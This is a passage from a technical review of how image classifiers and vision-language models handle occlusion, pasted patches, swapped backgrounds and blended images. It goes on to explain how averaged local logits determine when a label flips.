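Swin and DeiT are transformers, and the other two are CNNs. The best transformer came within 3 points of people at both levels of occlusion. With 184 pictures, the 95 per cent interval for a score of 77 per cent is plus or minus about 6 points, so the test can't show whether a gap this small is real. It does show that the large gap of 2019 had nearly closed for this kind of picture.

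The transformers' advantage was not specific to occlusion. On the full test set, the accuracy of Swin-B with mixup fell from 89.4 per cent with nothing hidden to 59.7 with more than half hidden, a loss of 29.7 points. ResNet-50 fell from 79.3 to 46.8, a loss of 32.5. The two networks were 12.9 points apart with more than half hidden, a much smaller gap than the earlier 70 per cent against 0.1. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that all the networks lost accuracy at about the same rate, and that a network's accuracy on unoccluded pictures predicts its rank on occluded ones well.

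### Solid and scattered occluders

The shape of an occluder can matter more than its area. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with fence-like grids and thin lines that hid the same fraction of the picture. Swin's accuracy was close to that of humans when boxes hid much of the picture, but well below it when lines or grids did. At the highest level of occlusion, with 70 to 90 per cent hidden, the reported difference in accuracy between solid and scattered occluders was about 9 points.

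A second test covered parts of each picture with squares of various sizes. Squares of 4 pixels or less reduced Swin's accuracy much more than people's, but there was little difference between the two with 16-pixel squares. Each of these tests used only five people and about 250 pictures, spread over many conditions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested a larger set of occlusion levels in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. CLIP is a type of model that learns from captioned pictures and can then classify a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on those classes. The researchers tested several versions on 18 classes of military vehicle, hiding between 0 and 100 per cent of each picture in steps of 5 percentage points. Every occluder was plain grey, including the simulated rain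 and snow.

The study's main measure is the area under the accuracy curve divided by the accuracy with nothing hidden. For one large ViT, this was 78.8 per cent for a solid mask sliding in from the left and 81.1 for six vertical bars, but only 62.2 for rain streaks and 60.4 for snow. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, the model's accuracy fell by 21.6 points for bars and 60.2 for rain.

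This study also compares architectures more cleanly, because one of its CNNs and one of its ViTs had similar sizes and the same accuracy on unoccluded pictures, 34.8 per cent. With the sliding mask, they were almost equally robust (72.2 for the CNN and 74.8 for the ViT). With snow, the ViT was much more robust (60.0 against 38.2). Van Woerden and colleagues attribute this to attention. In a CNN, scattered occluders corrupt many small neighbourhoods before the network combines distant regions. Both kinds of network still did much worse with snow than with the sliding mask.

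#### Robustness after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the task at hand. Van Woerden and colleagues used 16 training pictures per class, either to train only the final classification layer or to adjust the whole network. Both methods made the model look less robust to snow by their measure. Multiplying that measure by the accuracy on unoccluded pictures undoes the division and gives the model's approximate average accuracy over all levels of snow, which is the last column here:

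| Training | Accuracy, nothing hidden | Normalised area, snow | Average accuracy, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

Training the final layer raised accuracy by 28 points on unoccluded pictures but by almost nothing on average in snow. At 30 per cent snow, it lowered accuracy from 49.1 to 43.1. Training the whole network raised average accuracy in snow by more than 11 points, and the fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the original at every level. Its normalised score was lower mostly because it was more accurate on unoccluded pictures to begin with, so it is still the better choice for a snowy place.

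### Models that do better than people

Models now classify some heavily covered pictures much more accurately than people do. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions that they considered unlikely to occur even in enormous training sets collected from the web. Two of them cover the picture. "Geometric Shapes" scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures over it, and "Stickers" adds 100 to 1,200 squares cut from other photographs. The stickers are technically foreign patches, but at 16 by 16 pixels most of them are probably too small to show a recognisable object. On average, the shapes hid between 62 and 93 per cent of the object, depending on the level of distortion, and the stickers hid between 66 and 92 per cent.

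Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes, so guessing would give about 6 per cent. They averaged 34.3 per cent on shapes and 29.1 per cent on stickers, and the best human scores were 40.4 and 35.7. EVA-G, a ViT, had the highest scores of any model, 81.0 and 53.4. GPT-4o scored 54.2 and 36.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.9 and 38.1. Both are general-purpose models from 2024 that their makers have since replaced with much stronger ones. A ResNet-50 scored 21.2 per cent on shapes and 7.0 on stickers.

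These scores don't necessarily mean that the models recognise hidden objects better. Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the remaining background, because almost nothing of the object is visible at the higher levels of occlusion. A patch of water, for example, makes "fish" or "boat" a good guess. The short viewing time may also have put people at a disadvantage, whereas participants in the 2019 vehicle test had no time limit.

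The researchers also suggest that some models benefit from masked image modelling, a form of training in which a network fills in hidden parts of pictures. Their results on this are mixed. BEiT-v2-L, which was trained this way, scored 43.8 per cent on stickers, more than any person, but only 11.8 per cent on shapes, although the shapes hide about as much as the stickers.

Newer models have so far been tested differently. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions about altered pictures, including pictures with masks in the centre, at random positions or in a grid. On MMBench, the more visual of two question sets, the largest central mask was among the five most harmful severe alterations for three of the nine models in the main comparison. It lowered those three models'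 accuracy by 5.7 to 9.0 points. Enlarging the picture sixfold, which hides nothing, lowered the accuracy of all nine by 26 to 34 points.

Masks therefore seem to do these models little harm, though the test's format hides some of the damage. Molmo2-4B, which lost the 9.0 points, scored 88.5 per cent with the original pictures and about 45 per cent with no picture at all, so the mask removed about a fifth of the accuracy that the pictures had added. Many questions also concern something other than the object in the centre. The test included no human participants, so we can't tell from it whether people would have lost less.

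### Why removed patches overstate robustness

Classifiers tend to do better when objects are covered by blank patches than when the occlusion is real. With more than half of the object hidden, Swin-B with mixup scored between 73.1 and 79.3 per cent on the artificial occluders that Kassaw and colleagues tried, and 59.7 per cent on real ones. The real occluders appeared in different photographs, which may have been harder for other reasons, such as crowding, and this may explain some of the gap of 13 to 20 points. But the earlier paper *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found that TDAPNet, a network built to ignore occluded features, was reliable on artificial occlusion but did poorly on real occlusion.

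One cause is that the removed squares often coincide with the patches into which a ViT cuts its input. Each token is then either fully visible or fully blank, and attention can give the blank ones little weight. Removing half of the 196 patches leaves the other 98 intact. If an occluder instead hides pixels independently at random, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels stays untouched with probability (1 − r)^256, where r is the hidden fraction. With 5 per cent of the pixels hidden, that is about 2 in a million, so practically every token contains some of the occluder. Real snow and leaves are less evenly spread, but they also rarely follow the borders of patches. Kassaw and colleagues propose the same mechanism for the damage that very small occluders do to transformers.

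Blank patches also lack the textures of real occluders, and in OASIC these textures hurt classification more than grey masks did. A test that removes a fixed share of the whole image may leave much of the object visible, along with background that helps identify it.

For CNNs, blank patches can have the opposite effect and understate accuracy under real occlusion. ResNet-50 scored 0.1 per cent with half the image removed, but 46.8 per cent on real objects that were more than half hidden. The two tests differ in their number of classes and in their training, so the scores are not directly comparable, but real occlusion seems unlikely to have reduced ResNet-50 to guessing. The same can happen with transformers: an ordinary ViT-B in the tests by Kassaw and colleagues scored 47.7 per cent with real occluders and only 25.8 per cent with black boxes. Blank patches can therefore distort both the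 measured accuracy of each architecture and the difference between them.

Artificial occluders are more useful for ranking models. Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 combinations of network and training method under real occlusion and under five artificial kinds. The rankings agreed far more than expected by chance, and most models moved by only a place or two. Simple masks are therefore good enough for choosing between two quite different models.

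## What happens when part of another class is inserted

Inserting a piece of another object removes evidence for the host class, as a plain mask does, but also adds evidence for another class. The label can therefore change because too little evidence for the host remains or because the insert provides stronger evidence for another class. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing squares of ImageNet photographs with squares from other photographs.

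### Squares from other photographs

Earlier comparisons had mostly been between transformers and ResNet-50 or other CNNs of its generation. Lee and colleagues compared Swin, a transformer, with ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN of the same size and nearly the same accuracy. ConvNeXt cuts its input into patches like a transformer but then uses only convolution. On unaltered photographs, the "Tiny" versions scored 82.1 per cent (ConvNeXt-T) and 81.2 per cent (Swin-T), and the "Small" versions scored 83.1 per cent (ConvNeXt-S) and 83.2 per cent (Swin-S).

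The researchers replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the squares and counted an answer as correct only if it named the host class. Both networks lost accuracy as the replaced fraction grew, but ConvNeXt lost far more, and the gap kept widening. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which can give foreign patches little weight from the first layer on. This explanation fits an ordinary ViT better than Swin, because patches in Swin's early layers can exchange information only within small windows.

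Even a perfect classifier would score badly when the highest fractions of squares are replaced. If a tester draws hosts and donors at random from the same collection and replaces exactly half of the squares, host and donor have equal shares in every composite. No classifier that gives a single label can then give the host's class much more than half of the time.

Host accuracy also doesn't distinguish errors that predict the donor class from errors that predict a third class. The researchers didn't use squares from other images of the host class as a control, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from borders and stray textures instead of a competing class.

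### Whole objects as occluders

Lee and colleagues also built two test sets with larger occluders. For the Superimposed Masked Dataset (SMD), they pasted cut-out objects such as drones, popcorn and skateboards onto ImageNet photographs, covering about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of each image. None of these objects belongs to an ImageNet class, so SMD measures how much foreign objects distract a classifier, not how a donor class competes with the original class.

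With 10 per cent hidden, ConvNeXt-T scored 63.2 per cent and Swin-T 68.0. With 20 per cent hidden they scored 41.1 and 51.5, and with 30 per cent hidden, 38.6 and 49.9. All four networks lost between 15 and 23 points from 10 to 20 per cent hidden, but less than 3 points from 20 to 30. This pattern may come from the test images rather than a tipping point in the networks, because the pasted copies overlap at the higher levels, which may leave larger areas of the object uncovered.

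The Realistic Occlusion Dataset (ROD) contains photographs of more than 40 real objects, such as hammers, bananas and laptops, on a wooden table. The researchers moved a painted wooden block or piece of cardboard across each object in 12 steps. In this test, an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five predictions.

Swin's advantage largely disappeared on ROD. Swin-T scored 41.9 per cent and ConvNeXt-T 40.4, while ConvNeXt-S beat Swin-S by 48.4 to 44.3. Both ConvNeXts also beat both Swins on NVD, an older set of computer-generated scenes with a single occluder. The difference between the two designs holds only for scattered squares and for SMD, where Lee and colleagues pasted several copies of an object onto each picture, although they call it "incontrovertible". In the tests by van Woerden and colleagues, too, a CNN and a ViT were almost equally robust to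 a solid mask but differed widely in simulated snow. Transformers may therefore cope better with scattered interruptions than with foreign objects in general.

### Retraining with mixed patches

Lee and colleagues also used Patch Mixing to train networks from scratch, choosing at random between it, mixup and CutMix (which pastes in one rectangle). In Patch Mixing, they replaced squares on a 7 by 7 grid and divided the label between the two classes in proportion to area. They switched off random erasing, a standard step that blanks out parts of training images, because combining it with Patch Mixing removed too much information.

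The retrained ConvNeXts did about as well as the original Swins when the researchers inserted foreign squares. That is a large improvement, but on a test that closely resembles the training. With larger occluders the gains were much smaller. Each cell of this table gives accuracy before and after the change in training, in per cent:

| Network | Unaltered ImageNet | SMD | ROD (top five) | NVD (top five) |
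|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 → 82.1 | 47.6 → 48.9 | 40.4 → 42.6 | 25.4 → 26.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1 → 83.2 | 49.4 → 50.1 | 48.4 → 48.4 | 21.9 → 25.8 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 → 81.3 | 56.5 → 57.2 | 41.9 → 40.2 | 18.4 → 18.9 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 → 82.9 | 60.4 → 60.2 | 44.3 → 48.2 | 20.5 → 18.2 |

ConvNeXt-T improved at all three levels of SMD, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The average gain of 1.3 points is probably real for these two networks, but closes only about a seventh of the gap to Swin-T. The gain of 2.2 points on ROD is less certain. With roughly 500 occluded pictures in ROD, a score near 40 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 4 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because 12 pictures show the same object. The two Swins' scores changed by similar amounts in opposite directions. Some of the changes may come from switching off random erasing.

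Retraining had a clearer effect on shuffled pictures. Lee and colleagues cut photographs into 4, 16, 64 or 196 pieces and rearranged them. The smaller the pieces, the more the retrained ConvNeXts outperformed the originals, with the largest gap exceeding 20 per cent. The retrained ConvNeXt-S did almost exactly as well as the original Swin-S. This was the only test on which retraining consistently helped Swin.

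The retrained CNNs seem to have learned to classify from separate pieces, without needing them in the right order. This should help when an insert interrupts an object. It could hurt when the layout is a clue, for example when a cat's head sits on a dog's body.

The researchers also measured how much the inserted squares influenced each network. They hid random parts of a composite thousands of times, recorded how the class score changed, and added up the importance of the foreign squares. With the coarser grid, the total for ConvNeXt-T fell from 0.0201 to 0.0194 after retraining, compared with 0.0196 for the original Swin-T. With the finer grid, the totals for both versions of both networks were between 0.0196 and 0.0198. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the wide gap in accuracy, so this measurement adds little support for the idea that Swin ignores foreign patches.

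### Objects moved into another scene

A complete object pasted into a picture can affect more than the pixels it covers. In one picture that Rosenfeld and colleagues altered in 2018, a pasted keyboard partly covered a hot dog, and the detector labelled the hot dog both a sandwich and a doughnut. It also labelled the visible part of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard in another place, it labelled a hot dog a teddy bear. In a small side test, they pasted a keyboard at two positions far from a sign and sent both pictures to Google's text recognition, which returned "dog bi" for the sign in one and "La Cop" in the other.

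The detectors lost or shifted an object's bounding box more often than they changed its label. When detections could match regardless of class, the share of disturbed locations fell from 20.6 to 15.9 per cent, so changed labels alone account for about 5 points. The main cause of disturbance was the insert covering an object. At locations where it covered no more than a fifth of any object, the rate was 6.7 per cent.

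These detectors are long out of date. Some newer ones are still sensitive to where an object is inserted. Grounding DINO, for example, missed a generated robot in only some areas of a street. But that result is about the inserted object itself, so we can't infer from it whether current detectors still relabel the objects around an insert.

### Objects on the wrong background

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues tested networks on images with transplanted backgrounds and found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the least accurate scored 13.6 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class backgrounds, while the most accurate scored 7.8 points lower.

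They also estimated that their networks trained on nine broad classes needed the background for about 35 per cent of pictures, meaning that a network classified the full picture correctly but failed when the same object was on a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the failures must come from rough cutting and pasting.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the two-way comparison with a graded scale and tested 35 models, including CNNs, ViTs and versions of CLIP. They started with 12,321 objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the object by inpainting. A person supervised this step and rejected backgrounds where traces of the object were still visible.

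To measure how far apart two classes are, they compared the classes' rows in W, the weight table of a classifier's last layer. The classifier tends to confuse classes whose rows point in similar directions. For the rows u_i and u_j, the distance is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

where the dot product is divided by the lengths of the two rows. Bersch and colleagues averaged these distances over ten classifiers, after putting them on a common scale. For each background, they then ranked all classes by their distance from the class of the object that had originally stood there.

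Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairings. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size, position and border visibility. CLIP's accuracy fell too, despite its training on captions. Later classifiers therefore still depend on the background, and they become less accurate as the background becomes less suitable for the object.

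The scale is partly circular, because it uses distances derived from classifiers to predict classifiers' errors. Scales built from separately trained networks gave the same decline, though they also used ImageNet labels. Distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, produced a different curve. The result therefore concerns similarity between classes as measured by classifiers, which may differ from similarity as judged by people. With some backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes, accuracy rose with distance instead.

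Backgrounds alone also carry some information about the class. Six representative models, choosing from 1,000 classes, correctly identified the missing object from the empty background in 13.3 per cent of cases on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. When an object is placed on a background from another class, the background therefore provides competing evidence for a group of related classes, which may explain some answers that match neither the object nor the background.

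#### Near misses in a vision transformer

Bersch and colleagues examined how ViT-B/16, a standard ViT, processed 75,000 of these composites. The network computes its final scores from an extra token, the class token, which collects information from the patches. The researchers applied the same scoring step to each patch separately to see which class scored highest there.

In some errors, many patches favoured the right class but the class token did not. The right class was still in the top five in 98.7 per cent of these errors, usually in second place. However, most of the extra errors at greater distances came from composites in which few patches favoured the object.

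A rule that sometimes switched to the network's second choice corrected 4,277 of the near misses and made 456 right answers wrong. Including other errors it also fixed, the rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose its settings using the same images they tested it on, so the gain on new images might be smaller. Even so, the test shows that a wrong label doesn't always mean the network failed to detect the object.

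### Blends of two animals

Swapping a patch or a background adds new material in a block, while blended images allow a more gradual change from one class to another. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures between a duck and a rabbit. These images mix the two classes throughout, with no pasted parts or seams.

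The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, turns a written prompt into a list of numbers that guides the picture. Hu and colleagues mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

e(α) = (1 − α) e_duck + α e_rabbit

The researchers generated ten pictures for each combination of five values of α, from 0.3 to 0.7, and six settings for how closely the generator follows the prompt, for a total of 300. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same pictures, and the researchers compared only their probabilities for duck and rabbit classes.

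For people and classifiers alike, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers. Leaving out a small correction for careless answers, it is

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α_0)))

where α_0 is the point at which both answers are equally likely, and a larger β means a sharper switch. The slope at α_0 is β/4. These are some of the results at a middle setting of the generator (7.5):

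| | Switching point α_0 | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.432 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 8.5 |

The classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did. They could generally tell the animals apart, since seven of the eight classified all 120 pictures made from pure prompts correctly and the eighth made one mistake. The human switching point is a better standard than the middle of the scale, because α describes the prompt and not what the picture shows. The classifiers differ from the human switching point by only 0.03 to 0.08 at this setting.

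The difference in sharpness is also modest. By the simplified formula, as α increases by 0.1 around the switching point, the share of "rabbit" answers rises from about 22 to 78 per cent with a slope of 6.4, and from about 17 to 83 per cent with a slope of 8. The slopes are uncertain, too, because every reported value at this setting lies above the upper end of its own 95 per cent interval.

In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, the classifiers' switching points were closer to those of 20 people. The classifiers again usually switched more sharply than people, but several switched less sharply at the two highest generator settings. The ViT and the CNNs behaved much alike in both experiments, whereas ConvNeXt and Swin differed from each other when Lee and colleagues inserted foreign squares. This again suggests that transformers have an advantage with separate foreign patches but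 not with mixed evidence in general.

The test can't detect when a classifier wrongly chooses a third class. If a classifier gave "rabbit" a probability of 0.02, "duck" 0.01 and "kangaroo" 0.9, Hu and colleagues would count it as two-thirds in favour of "rabbit". The gradual curves therefore show how the balance between two classes shifts, but the classifier's top answer may have been neither.

### Vision-language models and altered animals

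Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, so they could describe a dog with a cat's head without choosing one label. Recent tests suggest that they often miss such oddities. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. People checked that each picture clearly showed the extra leg.

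Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, had to count the animals' legs in the altered pictures. They were right 2.1 per cent of the time on average, and 94 per cent of their answers gave the animal's usual number. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, scored 4.8 per cent. When 78 people did the same task, they counted correctly in 50 per cent of the altered pictures after seeing them for 0.2 seconds, and in 94 per cent after 2 seconds.

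This is almost the opposite of the instability seen in classifiers. An extra leg doesn't introduce a second class, and the question is about a number, so the animal's name should stay the same. The count should change, but it usually doesn't. A test that measured only flips would wrongly rate this behaviour as very stable.

Vo and colleagues also tried to find out where the information gets lost. They trained a simple classifier on features from the image-processing part of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The complete model's accuracy was 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing, because it answered "4" for nearly every five-legged animal.

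They conclude that the image part detects the extra leg and the language part overrides it with what it has learned about animals. This is plausible, but the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra editing step, so the simple classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing rather than the extra leg. Moondream-2B provides better evidence that the failure is avoidable. This much smaller model marks the location of each item it counts, and it scored 74.4 per cent on the altered animals.

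In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) took two kinds of MRI scan of the same brain and replaced the tumour region in one with the matching region from the other. Models then had to judge whether the tumour region and its surroundings belonged to the same kind of scan. The test covered five areas in total, including missing or altered parts of everyday objects, wrong counts and changed logos.

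Averaged over all five areas, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent on the original pictures to 46.7 on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7 to 46.6. The questions stated what is usually true before asking what the picture showed, which made the test harder. Cropped and enlarged views of the altered area helped these two models, but made little difference to several open models or lowered their accuracy. The averages don't show how well any model detected the spliced scans.

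Neither Vo and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested images of an animal with another species' head, so we can't tell from their results how the models would describe one. A cat's head on a dog is a much larger change than a fifth leg, and a model could notice it more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

### Gradual on average, abrupt in a single image

Accuracy over a set of images can fall smoothly even when the classifier's prediction for each image changes abruptly. Let R_i be the replaced fraction at which the classifier stops naming the host class of image i, and suppose that it doesn't return to that class later. Accuracy at the fraction r is then the share of images for which R_i is greater than r. If the values of R_i are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, accuracy falls in a straight line over that range.

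The steady declines measured by Lee and colleagues and by Bersch and colleagues are averages of this kind. They show that more foreign patches or a less suitable background make an error more likely, but not that a classifier gradually becomes less certain about any particular image. A tester would need to measure each image's host margin at every step to show that.

Blends and small scattered patches are the composites most likely to shift the margin gradually, because each step changes only a little of the evidence. This has been shown directly only for blends. Hu and colleagues worked with probabilities and found a fairly smooth transition, though most of the change happened within about a tenth of the blending scale, for people as well as classifiers. A quick switch between two animals is therefore not in itself a fault in a classifier.

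Whole objects and backgrounds are more likely to cause abrupt changes because they add a lot of evidence at once. The clearest example is the elephant that Rosenfeld and colleagues moved around an image of a living room. A new background can change the prediction for a single picture just as abruptly, as Xiao and colleagues found when they searched for misleading backgrounds. Swapping the head would presumably have a similar effect, because it removes some of the best evidence for the host and adds some of the best evidence for the donor at the same time.

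## Finding the cause: how local evidence is added up

In many classifiers, each logit for the whole image is an average of scores for separate regions, so it is fairly easy to trace which part of a composite changed the classifier's answer. Saved logits alone show only that the answer changed. The averaging also lets us calculate how much of an image an insert must cover before the label flips.

### From grid cells to logits

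A typical CNN turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell i holds a list of features, h_i, that describes the area around that position. Global average pooling takes the mean of the N = 49 lists. A linear head, a final layer that only multiplies by weights and adds constants, then computes the logits:

z = W h̄ + b, where h̄ = (1/N) Σ_i h_i

Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference. Applying the head to every cell and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

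z = (1/N) Σ_i (W h_i + b) = (1/N) Σ_i z_i

The local logits z_i are the scores the head computes from cell i alone. To obtain them from a trained network, a tester skips the pooling step and applies the existing head to each cell. This local readout needs no retraining. As with ordinary logits, only the differences between classes within a cell matter.

A cell's score can depend on distant pixels. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that each cell of ResNet-50 takes input from an area of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole photograph. Pixels near the centre of that area have much more influence than those at its edge.

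### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks in which each score depends only on one small patch. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 convolutions, which don't mix neighbouring positions. The resulting networks, called BagNets, score patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide for every class. They then average the scores, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result.

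With 33-pixel patches, the right class was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, this fell to 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. Top-one accuracy drops more. Xiang and colleagues measured 56.5 per cent for the 17-pixel version and 76.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet. Small patches are therefore enough to classify many photographs, but far from all.

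The design makes errors easy to trace. BagNet-33 labelled a photograph of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of sliced cucumber in it looked like the edges of a green apple. VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, also misclassified the photograph.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary CNNs also add up evidence this way by replacing separate patches of an image with their average colour. They measured how much the class logit changed when they replaced each patch alone, then compared the sum of these changes with the change from replacing all the patches at once. In a BagNet the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, but deeper networks such as ResNet-152 showed stronger interactions. Simple addition is therefore a good approximation for some CNNs and a rougher one for others, and the comparison did not include transformers.

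### A worked example

Suppose each cell of the original image scores 8 for the host class A and 2 for the donor class B. Each cell that shows the donor scores 2 for A and 10 for B. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that an insert changes only the cells it covers. With k donor cells out of 49, the logits are:

z_A = (8(49 − k) + 2k) / 49 = 8 − 6k/49

z_B = (2(49 − k) + 10k) / 49 = 2 + 8k/49

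Every donor cell lowers the host margin by 14/49, or about 0.29.

| Donor cells | Logit for A | Logit for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 3.63 | 0.959 |
| 20 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 0.571 |
| 21 | 5.43 | 5.43 | 0.500 |
| 22 | 5.31 | 5.59 | 0.429 |
| 49 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.0003 |

The classes tie at 21 donor cells. One more donor cell changes the label to B, although the probability of A falls only from 0.50 to 0.43. A tester who recorded only labels would see an abrupt change, even though the network's output moved by its usual small step. The label changes before the donor covers half the image because each donor cell favours B by 8, while each host cell favours A by only 6.

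Real cells differ much more from one another. Suppose that the "dog" score exceeds the "cat" score by 30 in each of six cells on a dog's head, and by a total of 114 across the other 43 cells. The margin is still 6, since (180 + 114)/49 = 6. If a cat's head replaces the dog's in those six cells, and the "cat" score is higher by 30 in each, the margin becomes (114 − 180)/49, or about −1.3. Changing 12 per cent of the image has flipped the label, without any unusual scores.

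Averaging can also produce a third class that does not score highest in any cell. If the original example included a class C, "fox", with a score of 7 in every cell, its average would always be 7, which is higher than both other logits whenever there are between 9 and 30 donor cells. The classifier would output "fox", although A scores highest in every host cell and B scores highest in every donor cell.

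### Why a small patch can win

In the example, a single donor cell could flip the label only with extreme scores. The other 48 cells favour A by 6 each, so the donor cell must favour B by more than 288. If its score for A stayed at 2, its score for B would have to exceed 290. Ordinary donor parts are unlikely to produce such a score, although a linear head sets no upper limit on it.

Patches made to mislead a classifier exploit this averaging. Xiang and colleagues optimised patches covering 3 per cent of the pixels in each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50 then misclassified 99.9 per cent of the photographs. The patches produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class. They also affected cells well beyond their borders, raising the share of cells with a wrong top class from 59.9 to 84.4 per cent. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial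 Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, similarly found that such patches usually create feature vectors with very large norms. These results show that a small region can dominate the average, but they do not show what usually happens with composites, because an ordinary part such as a cat's ear has not been optimised in this way.

Clipping raises local scores below a floor to the floor and lowers those above a ceiling to the ceiling. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 10, the most damaging cell possible scores 0 for A and 10 for B. Replacing a host cell with this one lowers the sum of the cells' margins by 16. That sum starts at 294, so an insert has to control at least 19 cells to flip the label, whatever its pixels look like. With a ceiling of 50, six cells would be enough.

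Clipping does not change the scores of the ordinary donor in the example, 2 and 10, because they already lie within the limits, so the label still flips at 22 cells. Clipping therefore protects against a few extreme scores, but not against an insert that covers much of the object or replaces its most informative part.

Limiting local scores can also reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. Xiang and colleagues limited them to between 0 and 5 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.0 per cent, but BagNet-17's fell from 95.9 to 87.9 and BagNet-9's from 92.5 to 73.8. They explain that networks with small patches classify relatively few cells correctly, so the correct cells need high scores to outweigh the rest. The exact scores seem to matter less with larger patches. Brendel and Bethge replaced every local score in BagNet-33 with 0 or 1,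 and top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original at the best thresholds.

#### Small objects need the opposite

Limiting each cell's influence makes small inserts less harmful, but it also makes small objects harder to recognise. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a relative of BagNets that scores patches of a chest X-ray separately and averages their logits. The model applies the sigmoid, a function that turns a logit into a probability, only after averaging, to avoid limiting the influence of patches with strong evidence. In the worked example, turning each cell's scores into probabilities before averaging would delay the flip from 22 to 25 cells, which makes the decision almost a majority vote.

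*C²A* (2026) favours small regions more strongly. Plain averaging dilutes a small finding, such as a lung nodule, with the healthy tissue around it, so the paper's method takes a weighted average with different weights for each disease. If all the weights are equal, the result is ordinary average pooling.

Suppose the worked example used such weights, with each cell's weight for a class proportional to the exponential of its score for that class. One ordinary donor cell would then raise B's logit to 9.9, above A's 8.0, and flip the label. This sensitivity to a single cell is useful when the classifier gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each disease, since one small nodule should be enough for a "yes". But it would make composites much less stable for a classifier that must give one label.

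### Evidence that the average conceals

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applied local readouts to five pretrained ImageNet classifiers: three CNNs, the transformer Swin, and MaxViT, which combines convolution with attention. All five average a 7 by 7 grid and have a linear head. In 93.7 to 94.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs, the readout ranked the correct class first in at least one cell overlapping the object's bounding box.

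The study then used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Accuracy was 3.8 to 23.3 per cent, but the right class ranked first in at least one cell in 30.6 to 56.9 per cent of the photographs. The first two columns of figures in this table are for ordinary ImageNet photographs and show how often the object's class ranked first in at least one background cell. All values are percentages.

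| Network | Background, object visible | Background, object masked | ImageNet-A, top one | ImageNet-A, top five | ImageNet-A, any cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3 | 24.6 | 3.8 | 16.6 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 28.7 | 7.2 | 24.8 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2 | 34.7 | 17.9 | 43.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin | 89.2 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 42.9 | 51.1 |
| MaxViT | 90.3 | 37.9 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 56.9 |

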